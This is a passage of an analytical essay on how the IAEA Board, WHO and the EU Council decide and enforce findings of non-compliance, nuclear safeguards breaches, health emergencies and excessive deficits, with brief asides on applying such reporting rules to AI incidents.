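South Korea reported its own laser experiments, in which scientists at a state institute had enriched about 200 milligrams of uranium in 2000. Inspectors then learned of older work on uranium conversion and plutonium. The government said the scientists had acted without its knowledge. Egypt's case began when Agency staff read scientific papers describing materials and activities that Egypt had not declared. Mohamed ElBaradei, an Egyptian who was Director General at the time, attributed the omissions to sloppiness and neglect. In both cases the Board's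 chair summed up the discussion and the Board adopted no resolution.

Libya had gone much further, working on enrichment for more than a decade and obtaining documents on how to design and build a nuclear weapon. In December 2003 its leader, Muammar Gaddafi, renounced the programme after months of secret talks with the United States and Britain. The Board found Libya in non-compliance but asked ElBaradei to report this to the Security Council "for information purposes only". Libya wanted to be sure that no member of the Council would use the report to justify an attack. The Council responded with a statement welcoming Libya's decision to give up the programme.

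Iran let in many inspectors but repeatedly delayed or withheld information about the enrichment programme it had hidden. Syria cooperated much less. After Israel bombed a building in the Syrian desert in September 2007, Syria cleared the site, let inspectors visit once and then refused to let them return. In 2011 the Board found Syria in non-compliance for failing to declare the building. The Board, like the OPCW, does not count abstentions as votes, so the finding passed with the support of only 17 of the 35 members.

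### How far the technical facts explain the results

The size of the hidden work and the country's cooperation can explain all five results without reference to politics. The two cooperative countries with small experiments received no finding of non-compliance. One of them, South Korea, had enriched 200 milligrams of uranium, less than a hundred-thousandth of 25 kilograms. Libya had a large programme but cooperated, and the Board reported it only for information. Iran and Syria had done serious work and cooperated less, and both faced a full referral.

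Relations with the United States explain the results equally well. South Korea and Egypt were American partners, Libya had just repaired relations with Washington, and Iran and Syria were adversaries. Both explanations fit all five countries, so only the details of the cases can help decide between them.

A sixth country, Romania, provides some evidence that politics influenced the Board's decisions. In 1992 Romania's new government disclosed that the communist regime had secretly separated about 100 milligrams of plutonium. The amount was tiny and the government cooperated, but the Board still informed the Security Council. It could have done the same with South Korea, especially since it had used this mild option for Libya only eight months before its decision on South Korea. South Korea had also cooperated poorly at first. Findlay cites Pierre Goldschmidt, then the Agency's deputy head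 for safeguards, who recalled that South Korea had refused to let inspectors visit its laser centre in 2002 and 2003.

South Korea lobbied hard in Washington against a referral to the Security Council. Officials on the State Department's Korea desk did not want an ally treated like Iran, but John Bolton, a more senior official in the department, suggested reporting South Korea, possibly to clear the way for reporting Iran. The American ambassador eventually told the Board that the violation was not worth taking to the Council. Goldschmidt called the result "an unfortunate precedent" with partly political motives, and thought it helped Egypt avoid a finding of non-compliance a few months later.

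Politics influenced the timing in Iran's case more than the result. When the Board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005, it had known about many of the breaches for well over a year. It had delayed a finding in 2004 while Britain, France and Germany negotiated with Iran, and acted only after the talks collapsed and Iran resumed converting uranium. Russia and China still opposed referring Iran to the Security Council, so the three European countries removed the referral from their draft resolution, and Russia and China abstained. Iran then began removing the Agency's seals from enrichment equipment, and in February 2006 the Board reported Iran to the Council with Russian and Chinese support.

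Western hostility explains Syria's case less well than the table might suggest. The United States waited seven months after the bombing before giving the Agency its evidence that the building was a reactor. ElBaradei suspected that Western governments did not press the matter because they hoped to draw Syria away from Iran. Britain and the United States had also kept their talks with Libya secret from the Agency. A powerful member with its own intelligence can thus influence a case long before the Board votes by choosing when to tell the inspectors.

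### Iran's second finding and a report 15 months late

On 12 June 2025 the Board again found Iran in non-compliance, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions. The resolution, IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), concerned three undeclared places linked to a secret nuclear programme that Iran had run until the early 2000s. Since 2019 Iran had failed to credibly explain uranium particles that inspectors had found, or to say where the material and equipment had gone. The Board also found that the Agency could not verify that Iran had diverted no nuclear material. But it postponed deciding "the timing and content" of its report to the Security Council.

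| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 13–24 June 2025 | Israel bombs Iran, and the United States strikes three nuclear sites on 22 June |
| 2 July | Iran's president signs a law suspending cooperation with the Agency |
| 9 September | Iran and the Agency agree in Cairo on how inspections could resume |
| Late September | UN sanctions return |
| 20 November | The Board demands an account of Iran's uranium, and Iran ends the Cairo agreement |
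| 28 February 2026 | A new war with the United States and Israel begins |
| 10 June | The Board repeats its finding by 21 votes to 3 with 10 abstentions, still without a report |
| 9 September | The Board reports Iran by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions |

Many of these dates come from a report by the current Director General, Rafael Grossi, that the Iranian news site Tabnak published in November 2026. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) covers the June 2026 vote, and Murphy's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) covers the September vote.

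The Board took 19 weeks to report Iran after its first finding and almost 15 months after its second. When the United States, Britain, France and Germany proposed the second referral, they told the Board that it had a "mandatory obligation" to report. Their speech, the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), also lists five meetings at which the Board had not reported Iran, and explains that members wanted to give Iran time to change course. The possibility of a report can be a useful threat, but the threat weakens each time the Board meets without making one. The war makes it hard to tell whether reporting Iran sooner would have achieved more. By September 2026 the report gave the Council little new information, because its members were already receiving the Director General's reports under the restored sanctions.

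Findlay noted in 2015 that support for non-compliance findings had fallen with each vote from Iraq in 1991 to Syria in 2011, and saw this as evidence that the Board was becoming more political. The decline did not continue in the recent votes. The second finding against Iran received 19 votes in favor, and the referral received 23. The comparison is rough because the Board's membership keeps changing.

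### What the finding did and did not cause

Israel attacked the day after the finding, but this is weak evidence that the finding caused the attack. UN Geneva (2025) mentions reports of an impending Israeli strike in its account of the vote, and an operation of that size takes long preparation. President Trump's 60-day period for reaching a nuclear deal had also just run out. The finding may have made the attack easier to defend in public or influenced the choice of day, but the order of events doesn't prove that it did either.

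UN sanctions returned through a separate procedure. Britain, France and Germany used the automatic-return clause of the 2015 nuclear deal, which did not require a finding from the Board, though the finding probably strengthened their case. Britain's ambassador to the Agency told the Board that the Security Council had reimposed six resolutions (Kitsell, 2025).

There is better evidence that the Agency loses some cooperation when its Board passes formal resolutions. After the referral in 2006, Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access. Iran responded to the June 2025 finding by announcing a new enrichment site and better centrifuges for its plant at Fordow, according to DW. *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (Davenport, 2025) reported that the Board's November 2025 resolution prompted Iran to cancel the Cairo agreement. But the Agency lost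 most of its access after the bombing, when it withdrew its inspectors for safety, and nobody can know how much Iran would have cooperated without the bombing.

Iran rejects the finding of non-compliance. In *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*, its ambassador, Najafi (2026), argued that Article XII.C requires credible, verifiable evidence of a breach, and that the Agency has never reported the diversion of even "one gram" of material. But a country can also breach its agreement by failing to declare material or facilities, and the Board's case against Syria rested on an undeclared building.

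Najafi also argued that the attacks had made it impossible to give inspectors safe access. This argument has some force. The Associated Press reported that in the week of the vote, the United States destroyed five Iranian oil tankers and Iran hit American targets in Jordan. But the finding concerned Iran's conduct before the attacks. Iran could also still send the Agency written figures on its uranium during the war, though it may fear that its enemies would use them to choose targets.

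By 13 November 2026, the only Iranian nuclear site inspectors had recently been able to visit was the Bushehr power plant, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Before the strikes, the Agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent, enough for ten weapons if enriched further. The Agency still cannot say how much survives. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the Security Council is unlikely to act because Russia and China oppose action.

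### Goldschmidt's standing resolution

Goldschmidt, who left the Agency in 2005, has spent years trying to make the Council's response automatic. *Safeguards Noncompliance* (2010) calls the international response to such cases the weakest link in efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Since January 2006 he has proposed that the Security Council adopt in advance a binding resolution that names no country and triggers three steps automatically whenever the Agency finds a state in non-compliance.

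The measures centre on inspection. A later version, Goldschmidt (2008), includes a model agreement, the "Temporary Complementary Protocol", that would give inspectors more than their usual powers until they had resolved the case. The country would also have to suspend uranium enrichment and the reprocessing of spent fuel. In *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* (2009), Goldschmidt stresses that the plan would not affect countries in good standing and therefore needs a clear definition of non-compliance.

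Under the plan, the permanent members could veto the standing resolution, but once it was adopted they could not veto its use against an ally. Repealing it would take a new resolution, which any permanent member could veto, so the Council would have a rule that is hard to change, as Kydland and Prescott recommended. For the same reason, Russia, China or the United States might refuse to adopt it.

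Governments still have to carry out automatic measures. Russia and China, for example, do not accept that the sanctions on Iran validly returned in 2025. A country found in non-compliance under Goldschmidt's resolution could likewise turn to a great power that refused to recognise the finding.

### A higher price for each finding

If a finding of non-compliance automatically brought heavy consequences, the Board might make fewer of them. It has already avoided the term to keep a case from escalating. In early 1993 it gave North Korea a last chance to admit inspectors to two more sites and deliberately left "non-compliance" out of the resolution, despite strong evidence. In 2005 Russia and China let the finding against Iran pass only after the European countries had removed the referral to the Security Council.

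The Board's past votes give an idea of the risk. If automatic measures had turned every abstention into a vote against, the finding against Syria would have tied at 17 to 17 and failed. Both findings against Iran would have survived, by 22 to 13 in 2005 and by 19 to 14 in 2025. These figures assume that no supporter would have changed sides, which is optimistic, because a finding would have had more serious consequences.

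Fewer findings could still produce more action. Suppose, with invented numbers, that out of 100 deserving cases the Board now makes 60 findings and the Council acts on 18 of them. With automatic measures, there would be more action as long as the Board made more than 18 findings. But a finding has some value even if the Council does nothing, because it warns other governments and companies that sell nuclear equipment. Let a finding alone be worth 1 and action add a further v. The present system is then worth 60 + 18v, and an automatic one with n findings is worth n(1 + v). They are equal when

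n = (60 + 18v)/(1 + v).

If action adds as much as the finding itself (v = 1), the automatic system does better when the Board makes more than 39 findings. If action adds four times as much as the finding, the threshold falls to 27.

Automatic measures could also discourage countries from coming forward. South Korea reported its own experiments, and Libya cooperated partly because it expected a mild report. Either might have stayed silent if disclosure had automatically led to a suspension of its nuclear work. Goldschmidt's emphasis on inspection reduces this problem, since a country that is already opening its sites loses little by granting wider access. Exempting countries that report themselves before inspectors discover the activity would reduce the problem further, though the Agency would then have to judge whether the disclosure was complete.

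Findlay opposes making the process "machine-like and automatic". No case has followed the path laid down in the Statute, and no definition of non-compliance would settle the hardest ones, where the evidence is suspicious but inconclusive. This is a strong argument for letting the Board judge whether a country has complied, but a much weaker one for waiting 15 months to report a finding the Board has already made. The Board could keep its discretion to judge compliance and set itself a deadline of, say, 30 days for reporting a finding of non-compliance.

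The votes on Iran suggest that such a deadline might not have prevented the findings, because more members supported each referral than the finding before it (27 votes after 22, and 23 after 19). But some of those votes may have come from members who lost sympathy for Iran during the delay. A deadline would also not affect countries that escape a finding altogether. For those cases, the Board could require itself to vote and give reasons whenever the Director General reports a breach. Under that rule, the United States would have had to explain on the record why South Korea deserved a milder response than Romania.

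Some of the pressure would probably move to the Director General, who decides what reaches the Board. As Director General, ElBaradei was reportedly active in drafting reports and sometimes suggested waiting until the facts were clearer. After inspectors found particles of highly enriched uranium in Egypt in 2007 and 2008, the Egyptian ambassador wrote a letter accusing the Agency of incompetence or bad faith. ElBaradei threatened to give the Board a detailed account of Egypt's own failings unless the ambassador withdrew the letter. Egypt sent a conciliatory reply within days, and the Board never received a special report on the particles.

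## The World Health Organization and declarations of emergency

The Director-General of the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, alone decides whether an outbreak is an international emergency, after hearing a committee of experts. At the IAEA, the Board makes the decision, though the Director General influences what it sees. Countries have much less freedom over reporting to WHO. A country must answer four questions about an outbreak and notify WHO if at least two answers are yes. Both WHO procedures are in the International Health Regulations, a treaty with 196 parties that governments rewrote in 2005 after the SARS outbreak.

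### What a country has to report

Governments last amended the Regulations through the World Health Assembly's *Strengthening preparedness for and response to public health emergencies* (2024). Annex 2 sorts outbreaks into three groups. Countries must always report one group, made up of smallpox, polio, SARS and human influenza of a new subtype, even if they have only one case. The 2005 version covered only polio from wild virus, but the UK Government's *International Health Regulations 2005 UK National Focal Point communications protocol* gives the current entry as polio "due to polioviruses", which would include mutated vaccine virus. A list like this could also work for AI incidents.

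The second group includes cholera, pneumonic plague, yellow fever and Ebola. Officials must always assess these diseases with the four questions. The third group is any other event that might concern other countries. The 2024 amendments added a specific mention of clusters of severe respiratory disease of unknown cause, a description that fits the first COVID-19 cases in Wuhan.

A country must notify WHO of an event within 24 hours of assessing it if the event meets at least two of four criteria: its impact on public health is serious, it is unusual or unexpected, it carries a significant risk of international spread, or it carries a significant risk of restrictions on international travel or trade. Countries are also supposed to be able to assess urgent reports within 48 hours, so WHO should hear of a serious outbreak within about three days.

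Annex 2 therefore combines a rule with standards. The required number of yes answers is fixed at two, but whether an event is "serious" or "unusual" is a matter of judgement. To guide that judgement, the annex breaks the four questions into 11 smaller ones, and a yes to any of these counts as a yes to the larger question it falls under. Some are very easy to satisfy. For example, the risk of travel or trade restrictions counts as significant if foreign officials or international media have asked for more information.

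The Ebola outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2026 shows how the test works. The facts in the table come mainly from Business Today's *Why WHO has declared the Ebola outbreak in DR Congo and Uganda* (2026) and were known by 16 May.

| Question | Facts | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Serious impact? | 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths in Ituri province, at least four of them health workers | Yes |
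| Unusual or unexpected? | Clusters of unexplained deaths, and a strain, Bundibugyo, with no approved vaccine or treatment | Yes |
| Risk of international spread? | Two confirmed cases in Uganda's capital among travellers from Congo | Yes |
| Risk of travel or trade restrictions? | Earlier Ebola outbreaks led countries to impose them | Yes |

Congo's duty to report would have begun well before 16 May. A single confirmed case would have been enough to answer yes to the first question, because Ebola kills many of the people it infects, and to the fourth, because of what happened in earlier outbreaks. Officials would not have needed to predict how far the disease would spread.

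### How well the four questions work

*Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases* (Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues, 2012) tested Annex 2 on 175 past events, such as the appearance of a new pathogen or of drug resistance. One investigator answered its four questions using only what was known at the time. Three experts, who did not see those answers, then judged with hindsight which events had been of international concern.

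| | Of international concern | Not of international concern |
|---|---|---|
| Annex 2 requires a report | 44 | 80 |
| Annex 2 requires no report | 2 | 49 |

The test caught 44 of the 46 important events, or 96 per cent, but it also required reports on 80 of the other 129. It is better than no reporting if the benefit of catching one important event outweighs the burden of handling about two false alarms. That is very likely, since a false alarm takes up some WHO staff time and a missed epidemic can kill thousands of people. The number of reports is also small. According to *Assessment of Public Health Events through International Health Regulations, United States, 2007–2011* (Kohl, Arthur and colleagues, 2012), the United States had reported 24 events by the end of 2011, or about five a year.

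The investigator and the experts agreed 96 per cent of the time on the risk of travel and trade restrictions and 81 per cent of the time on the risk of international spread. They agreed 58 per cent of the time on whether an event was "unusual" and 50 per cent of the time on whether it was "serious", the latter no better than chance. The test as a whole missed so few events because the investigator tended to answer yes and needed only two yeses.

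Because the study used only one investigator, it cannot show whether officials in different countries would give the same answers. In an earlier test, summarised by Edelstein and colleagues, national offices assessed the same events and showed high agreement. But the test checked accuracy on only nine events. It also found that officials who relied on their own judgement reported fewer events than a strict reading of Annex 2 would require.

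In practice, most national offices seem to follow Annex 2. *A survey of International Health Regulations National Focal Points experiences* (Packer, Halabi and colleagues, 2021) covered 121 of the offices that deal with WHO. Of those that had notified WHO of an event, 76 per cent had relied mostly or completely on the annex. Only 5 per cent said they had ever chosen not to notify, though officials may have been reluctant to admit this in a survey that WHO staff helped to conduct.

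WHO can follow up media reports and other sources without waiting for the affected country to report an outbreak, and the country then has 24 hours to reply. Other countries are supposed to report any cases that reach them. If the affected country turns down WHO's help and the risk is great enough, WHO should share what it knows with other governments. A country can still hide an outbreak for a while, but it gains less by doing so than a company gains by hiding an AI incident when it holds the only logs.

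### One official decides

The Regulations define a "public health emergency of international concern" as an "extraordinary event" that poses a health risk to other countries through the spread of disease and may require a coordinated international response. Under Article 12, the Director-General must consider the affected country's information, the Annex 2 questions, the committee's advice, the scientific evidence, and the risks of harm to health, international spread and interference with international traffic. The article does not weight these factors or set a threshold.

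The Director-General also controls much of the procedure, choosing the committee's members from a roster of experts and deciding when it meets. No government has a vote or a veto. The affected country can present its case, and the committee should include an expert nominated by that country, but the country cannot postpone the meeting. If the country disagrees that there is an emergency, the Director-General can go to the committee after 48 hours.

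A declaration has little legal force. The Director-General issues temporary recommendations, which are not binding and expire after three months unless renewed. Opinio Juris' *The Declaration of a Public Health Emergency of International Concern* (2020) points out that countries did not comply with these recommendations in earlier emergencies. A declaration's practical effects come from how governments, donors and airlines react, which can help or harm the affected country.

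WHO made its first declaration on 25 April 2009, for a new strain of influenza. It declared emergencies for polio and Ebola in 2014, Zika in 2016, Ebola again in 2019, COVID-19 in 2020 and mpox in 2022 and 2024. It held ten committee meetings on MERS, a deadly respiratory disease first found in Saudi Arabia, without declaring an emergency. The table shows how WHO came to declare four of these emergencies.

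| Date | Outbreak | Reported cases | Committee's advice | Emergency declared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 August 2014 | Ebola, West Africa | About 1,700 | For | Yes |
| 17 October 2018 | Ebola, Congo | About 220 | Against | No |
| 12 April 2019 | Ebola, Congo | About 1,200 | Against | No |
| 14 June 2019 | Ebola, Congo | About 2,100 | Against | No |
| 17 July 2019 | Ebola, Congo | About 2,500 | For | Yes |
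| 23 January 2020 | COVID-19 | 581 | Divided, too early | No |
| 30 January 2020 | COVID-19 | 7,818 | For | Yes |
| 23 June 2022 | Mpox | About 3,000 | Against | No |
| 23 July 2022 | Mpox | Over 16,000 | Majority against | Yes |

### Two Ebola outbreaks and the fear of closed borders

WHO published its first official notice of the West African outbreak on 23 March 2014. The committee did not meet until 6 August, by which time Guinea, Liberia, Nigeria and Sierra Leone had all reported cases. It then found that the outbreak met all three parts of the definition. The delay arose because Margaret Chan, then Director-General, had not called a meeting sooner. Internal emails the Associated Press published in 2015 show that senior officials had discussed a declaration in June but worried that it would anger the affected governments and damage their economies. The epidemic eventually killed more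 than 11,000 people.

Congo's outbreak began in August 2018. At its first two meetings, the committee thought the disease might reach neighbouring countries but was unlikely to go further. By the third meeting, in June 2019, it had reached Uganda. The committee accepted that the event was extraordinary and might spread internationally, yet still advised against a declaration. Its acting chair, Preben Aavitsland, told reporters that a declaration would gain nothing and could do a lot of damage, since countries might close their borders and airlines might stop flying. In July the committee changed its advice after a case in Goma, a city of about two million people on the Rwandan border. It also wanted the world to pay more attention to the outbreak, which is not part of the definition of an emergency either.

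The fear of border closures was reasonable. In late 2014 Australia and Canada stopped issuing visas to people from the worst-affected West African countries, against WHO's advice. Closures can also make an outbreak worse by keeping out doctors and supplies. But Mullen, Potter and colleagues (2020) argue in *An analysis of International Health Regulations Emergency Committees* that the Regulations do not let the committee weigh such political considerations, and that it should stick to the technical evidence.

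The text is less clear than they suggest, because Article 12 does list the risk of interference with international traffic. A committee member could argue that this includes interference caused by the declaration itself. But Annex 2 treats likely travel and trade restrictions as a reason to notify WHO, so it would be odd if the same restrictions then became a reason not to declare an emergency. Another problem with the argument is that countries that overreact to declarations would make WHO less likely to issue them.

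### COVID-19 and mpox

The COVID-19 committee first met on 22 January 2020 and decided that it needed more information from China. The next day its members were almost equally divided and concluded that it was too early to declare an emergency. Some objected to the "restrictive and binary nature" of the choice. A week later, when reported cases had grown 13-fold and 18 countries outside China had cases, the committee recommended a declaration. Jee (2020), a member of the committee, explains in *WHO International Health Regulations Emergency Committee for the COVID-19 outbreak* that one purpose of a declaration is to get countries with weak health systems to prepare promptly. Waiting for the disease to spread partly defeats that purpose.

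An independent panel requested by WHO's members concluded in 2021 that the outbreak probably met the definition by 22 January. It also found that many countries did too little in February, after the declaration. The week's delay in declaring an emergency may therefore have mattered less than the weak response that followed.

President Trump accused WHO of favouring China and suspended American funding in April 2020. Recordings obtained by the Associated Press give some evidence that WHO handled China carefully. In early January, WHO officials complained privately that China was holding back data, while WHO praised the country in public. This caution fits the earlier point about information, since WHO had few other ways to learn what was happening in Wuhan. The recordings do not show that China influenced the committee's advice. The timing also counts against the idea that WHO simply went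 easy on powerful countries, because it delayed only a week over China's outbreak after refusing three times in eight months to declare an emergency over Congo's.

Mpox, a viral disease that causes a painful rash, began spreading in 2022 through countries that had never had an outbreak. In June the committee advised against a declaration, noting that there were few severe cases. At the second meeting, in July, nine members opposed a declaration and six supported it. Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, the Director-General, declared an emergency anyway. This was the first time a Director-General had overruled a committee, according to Hemmat and colleagues (2025), in *How have PHEIC determinations changed since the COVID-19 pandemic?*

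Tedros addressed each of the five factors in Article 12 when he announced the decision, and WHO published the committee's arguments on both sides, including some members' concern about stigma, since most of the patients were men who have sex with men. Outsiders could therefore see that the Director-General had departed from the committee's advice and why. The 2014 delay was much harder to challenge because Chan had not called a meeting, so there was no advice to publish or decision to explain.

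### How consistent the committees have been

Mullen and colleagues examined the public statements from 66 committee meetings on nine outbreaks between 2009 and early 2020. They looked for each part of the definition and found that committees used the same words in different ways. The influenza and Zika committees cited gaps in scientific knowledge as part of what made those events "extraordinary". MERS and COVID-19 also came from new viruses that scientists knew little about, yet the committees never called them extraordinary. The polio committee counted the annual pilgrimage to Mecca towards the risk of international spread. The MERS committee did not list it as a factor, although MERS was spreading in Saudi Arabia.

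The committees also did not always require all three parts of the definition. When the Zika committee recommended a declaration in February 2016, its statement mentioned neither the risk of international spread nor the need for a coordinated response. Later that year, the yellow fever committee mentioned both but advised against a declaration.

Hemmat and colleagues extended the analysis to 101 statements, up to November 2023. They also found inconsistent reasoning, but saw improvement after COVID-19 began. The average statement grew from about 1,000 words to 3,000, and the mpox committee was the first to discuss all three parts of the definition in detail. But when WHO ended the mpox emergency in 2023, the statement again did not discuss each part.

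These studies are better evidence that committees explained their decisions poorly than that the decisions were bad. A committee may have discussed every part of the definition and published only some of what it said, and the outbreaks differed in ways that could justify different decisions. Interpreting the statements also takes judgement. Mullen and colleagues concluded that the 2009 influenza committee had considered the event extraordinary, while Hemmat and colleagues found no explicit mention of this in its decision to declare an emergency. A stronger test would be to give the same file to several separate panels and compare their answers, as the earlier test of Annex 2 did with national offices.

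Mullen and colleagues recommend writing guidelines on how to interpret each part of the definition, including legal experts on the committees, and issuing statements that list the evidence for and against each part. The Director-General would still make the decision, but selective enforcement would be easier to detect, because a committee that called one new virus extraordinary would have to explain why the next one was not.

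### The pandemic emergency and the 2026 declaration

The 2024 amendments added a higher tier, the "pandemic emergency", for international emergencies caused by a communicable disease. The disease must be spreading widely in several countries, overwhelming their health systems and causing substantial social or economic disruption, or be at high risk of doing each of these. It must also require rapid international action involving the whole of government and society. The Director-General decides whether to declare either tier. The articles on recommendations and on access to medicines apply to both, so the higher tier mainly adds a stronger warning.

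The amendments took effect on 19 September 2025, according to WHO's *Amended International Health Regulations enter into force* (2025). They bind every party that did not reject them in time. The United States sent its rejection on 18 July 2025, as New India Abroad's *US rejects WHO pandemic changes to global health rules* (2025) reported. Italy and Israel also announced rejections. The United States objected that the changes threatened its sovereignty, although WHO's recommendations remain non-binding. WHO lost its largest funder when the United States left in January 2026.

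On 17 May 2026 Tedros declared an international emergency over the Ebola outbreak in Congo and Uganda, but not a pandemic emergency. WAM's *WHO declares Ebola outbreak in Congo, Uganda a global public health emergency* (2026) gives the figures that Africa's public health agency had published two days earlier. In each of the four earlier cases, the committee met before the declaration, but dpa-AFX's *Ebola Outbreak In Central Africa Declared International Emergency* reports that this time it had not yet met. Article 12 gives some support for this sequence. If the affected countries agree that there is an emergency, it requires the Director-General to seek the committee's views on what to recommend.

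The number of cases was close to that at the committee's first refusal in October 2018, and laboratories had confirmed only eight of the 2026 cases. There were good technical reasons to treat the two outbreaks differently. In 2026 the disease had already crossed a border and no approved vaccine existed, whereas health workers in 2018 were using an effective experimental one. WHO had also learned from criticism of its earlier delays. Outsiders cannot tell how much each factor mattered, because Article 12 sets no weights against which to check the decision.

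### A scale in place of yes or no

After the COVID-19 declaration, Tedros expressed frustration with the all-or-nothing choice and suggested an intermediate level. A milder alert could warn governments early without the shock of a full emergency and give a divided committee something to agree on. The committee in January 2020 wanted a step below the international emergency, but in the 2024 amendments governments added one above it. The new tier may still help a little, because WHO can now declare an emergency while saying that it is not the highest level. It could also lead governments to take the lower level less seriously.

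WHO has used a graded scale before, for influenza. In 2009 the scale had six phases, based on how the virus was spreading. WHO moved from phase 3 to phase 5 in the four days after its emergency declaration, and reached phase 6, a pandemic, in June. The phases did not measure how ill people became, and the 2009 virus was milder than many had feared. Britain, Japan and other countries had urged WHO in May to consider severity before moving to phase 6, partly because their own pandemic plans depended on the phase. Some vaccine contracts also took effect at phase 6, which led critics to suspect that drug companies had influenced the decision. In 2013 WHO replaced the scale with looser phases and advised countries to base their plans on their own risk assessments.

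That experience suggests that grades attract pressure wherever something valuable depends on them. An intermediate level can also delay the highest one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a full declaration does 10 units of harm through closed borders and lost trade, and prevents 40 if the outbreak is going to spread widely. If the chance of that is p, a declaration is worthwhile when 40p exceeds 10, or when p is above 25 per cent. A milder alert that does 2 units of harm and prevents 25 would be worthwhile once p exceeds 8 per cent, so the first warning comes much earlier. But the full declaration is now better than the milder alert only when 40p − 10 exceeds 25p − 2, or when p is above 53 per cent.

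The result also depends on governments reacting calmly to the milder alert. If they closed their borders anyway and the alert's cost rose to 8, the alert would never be the best choice. Doing nothing would be better below 25 per cent, and declaring a full emergency would be better above that.

Regional bodies can warn of an emergency earlier without changing WHO's system. The Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention, the African Union's health agency, can declare a continental emergency, a power that *From PHEIC to PHECs* describes as a pivotal development for Africa. It used this power for mpox on 13 August 2024, a day before WHO declared its second mpox emergency. Having two bodies makes it harder for one official to delay an alarm, though governments may not know which to follow if the two disagree.

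Mullen and colleagues propose dealing with travel and trade bans separately from the declaration. The Regulations already require a country that significantly restricts international traffic beyond WHO's recommendations to tell WHO within 48 hours and explain its health reasons. WHO may then ask the country to reconsider. If WHO published these explanations and its own view of them, the committee would have less reason to hold back a warning for fear that countries would close their borders. But WHO cannot force a country to lift a ban, and some of its largest donors impose such bans.

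## The European Union's deficit limits

The European Union's limits on government borrowing are far more precise than WHO's rules, which set no number of cases at which an outbreak becomes an emergency. A member's annual deficit should not exceed 3 per cent of GDP, and its public debt should not exceed 60 per cent. Anyone can compare a country's figures with these limits, but the Council, where national finance ministers vote on one another's cases, decides whether to act on a breach. In November 2003 the ministers declined to take the last step before sanctions against France and Germany, and by late November 2026 the EU had never fined a country for running too large a deficit.

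### From a number to a fine

The limits, 3 per cent of GDP for deficits and 60 per cent for debt, date from the Maastricht Treaty of 1992. They match if GDP grows by 5 per cent a year including inflation, because the debt of a country that borrows 3 per cent of GDP every year then settles at about 3/0.05 = 60 per cent. With growth of 3 per cent, the same deficit leads to debt of about 100 per cent. The treaty also qualifies both limits with standards. A deficit just over 3 per cent may be acceptable if the excess is exceptional and temporary, and debt above 60 per cent may be acceptable if it is falling fast enough.

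In 1997 the members added deadlines through the Stability and Growth Pact. Dutzler and Hable (2005), in *The European Court of Justice and the Stability and Growth Pact*, note that the Pact was mainly a German initiative. In 2003 the procedure had these steps:

| Step | Who acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Report on a country that exceeds a limit | Commission | None |
| Give an opinion on the report | Committee of financial officials | Two weeks |
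| Decide that the deficit is excessive and recommend a correction | Council | Three months after countries report their figures |
| Take effective action | The country | Four months at most |
| Find that the country has not done so | Council | Immediately afterwards |
| Give formal notice to cut the deficit | Euro-area ministers | One month |
| Impose sanctions, normally a deposit that becomes a fine after two years | Euro-area ministers | Two months |

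Exceeding a limit triggers only the report. The Council decides "after an overall assessment" whether a deficit is excessive, and under the treaty it "may" give notice and "may" impose sanctions. The Pact was stricter. Its regulation used "shall" for sanctions. In a resolution, the heads of government also invited the Council always to impose sanctions on a euro country that failed to act, and to give written reasons whenever it rejected a Commission recommendation.

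From the recommendation onwards, each decision needed two-thirds of the weighted votes, and the country concerned could not vote.

### The votes on France and Germany

The Council had found excessive deficits in France and Germany earlier in 2003. That autumn the Commission concluded that France had taken no effective action and that Germany's measures were inadequate. It recommended giving both countries formal notice, but offered each an extra year, until 2005, to bring its deficit below 3 per cent of GDP.

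Ministers voted on 25 November. Council of the EU (2003) lists the countries in favour of each proposal. The totals below use the treaty's voting weights at the time, which ranged from 2 for Luxembourg to 10 for each of the four largest countries. The totals were the same in the votes on France and on Germany.

| Proposal | Votes in favour | Votes needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find that the country had not acted adequately | 37 of 77 | 52 | Failed |
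| Give formal notice | 30 of 60 | 40 | Failed |
| Hold the procedure in abeyance | 40 of 60 | 40 | Adopted |

The proposal to suspend the procedures passed with exactly the votes it needed. It depended on Germany's 10 votes in the case against France and on France's 10 in the case against Germany. If neither country had been allowed to vote on the other, the suspension would have had 30 of 50 votes, four short of the 34 required. But formal notice would also have had only 30, so the Council would have been deadlocked.

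Countries that expected to exceed the limit had a reason to be lenient. Scoop's *The EU Stability and Growth Pact* reproduces a US diplomatic cable that attributes Italy's support for leniency to its fear of being in Germany's position a year later. Dutzler and Hable likewise blame the failure on accused countries and those that might be next backing each other. DW reported that Spain, the Netherlands, Finland and Austria objected to special treatment for the two largest economies. The Commission protested that the Council had not given adequate reasons, and that only a rule-based system could guarantee equal treatment.

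### What the Court annulled

The Commission sued, and in July 2004 the Court of Justice ruled in *Commission v Council* that the Council could not formally suspend a procedure unless the country was complying with the Council's recommendations or notice. The Council also could not rewrite its recommendations without a new proposal from the Commission, or adopt them under the voting rules for a different step. The Court therefore annulled the texts on both countries.

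The judges did not annul the failed votes, because without the required majority there was no decision to annul. They accepted that a procedure may stop in practice because ministers cannot agree, and confirmed that the Council may assess the economic data differently from the Commission. The ruling left open whether the Commission could ever force the Council to give notice. The economist Daniel Gros told VOA that the Council still made the final decision on fines but could no longer use whatever procedure it liked.

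The ruling left France and Germany roughly where a deadlock would have left them, with open procedures and no formal notice. In 2005 governments amended the Pact to allow longer deadlines and more mitigating factors. Germany missed the 2005 target, and in March 2006 the Council gave it formal notice with a new deadline of 2007. Greece had received the first such notice in February 2005, but it had a larger deficit and had misreported its figures, so the difference in treatment is weak evidence of bias against a smaller country.

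### Reversing the vote

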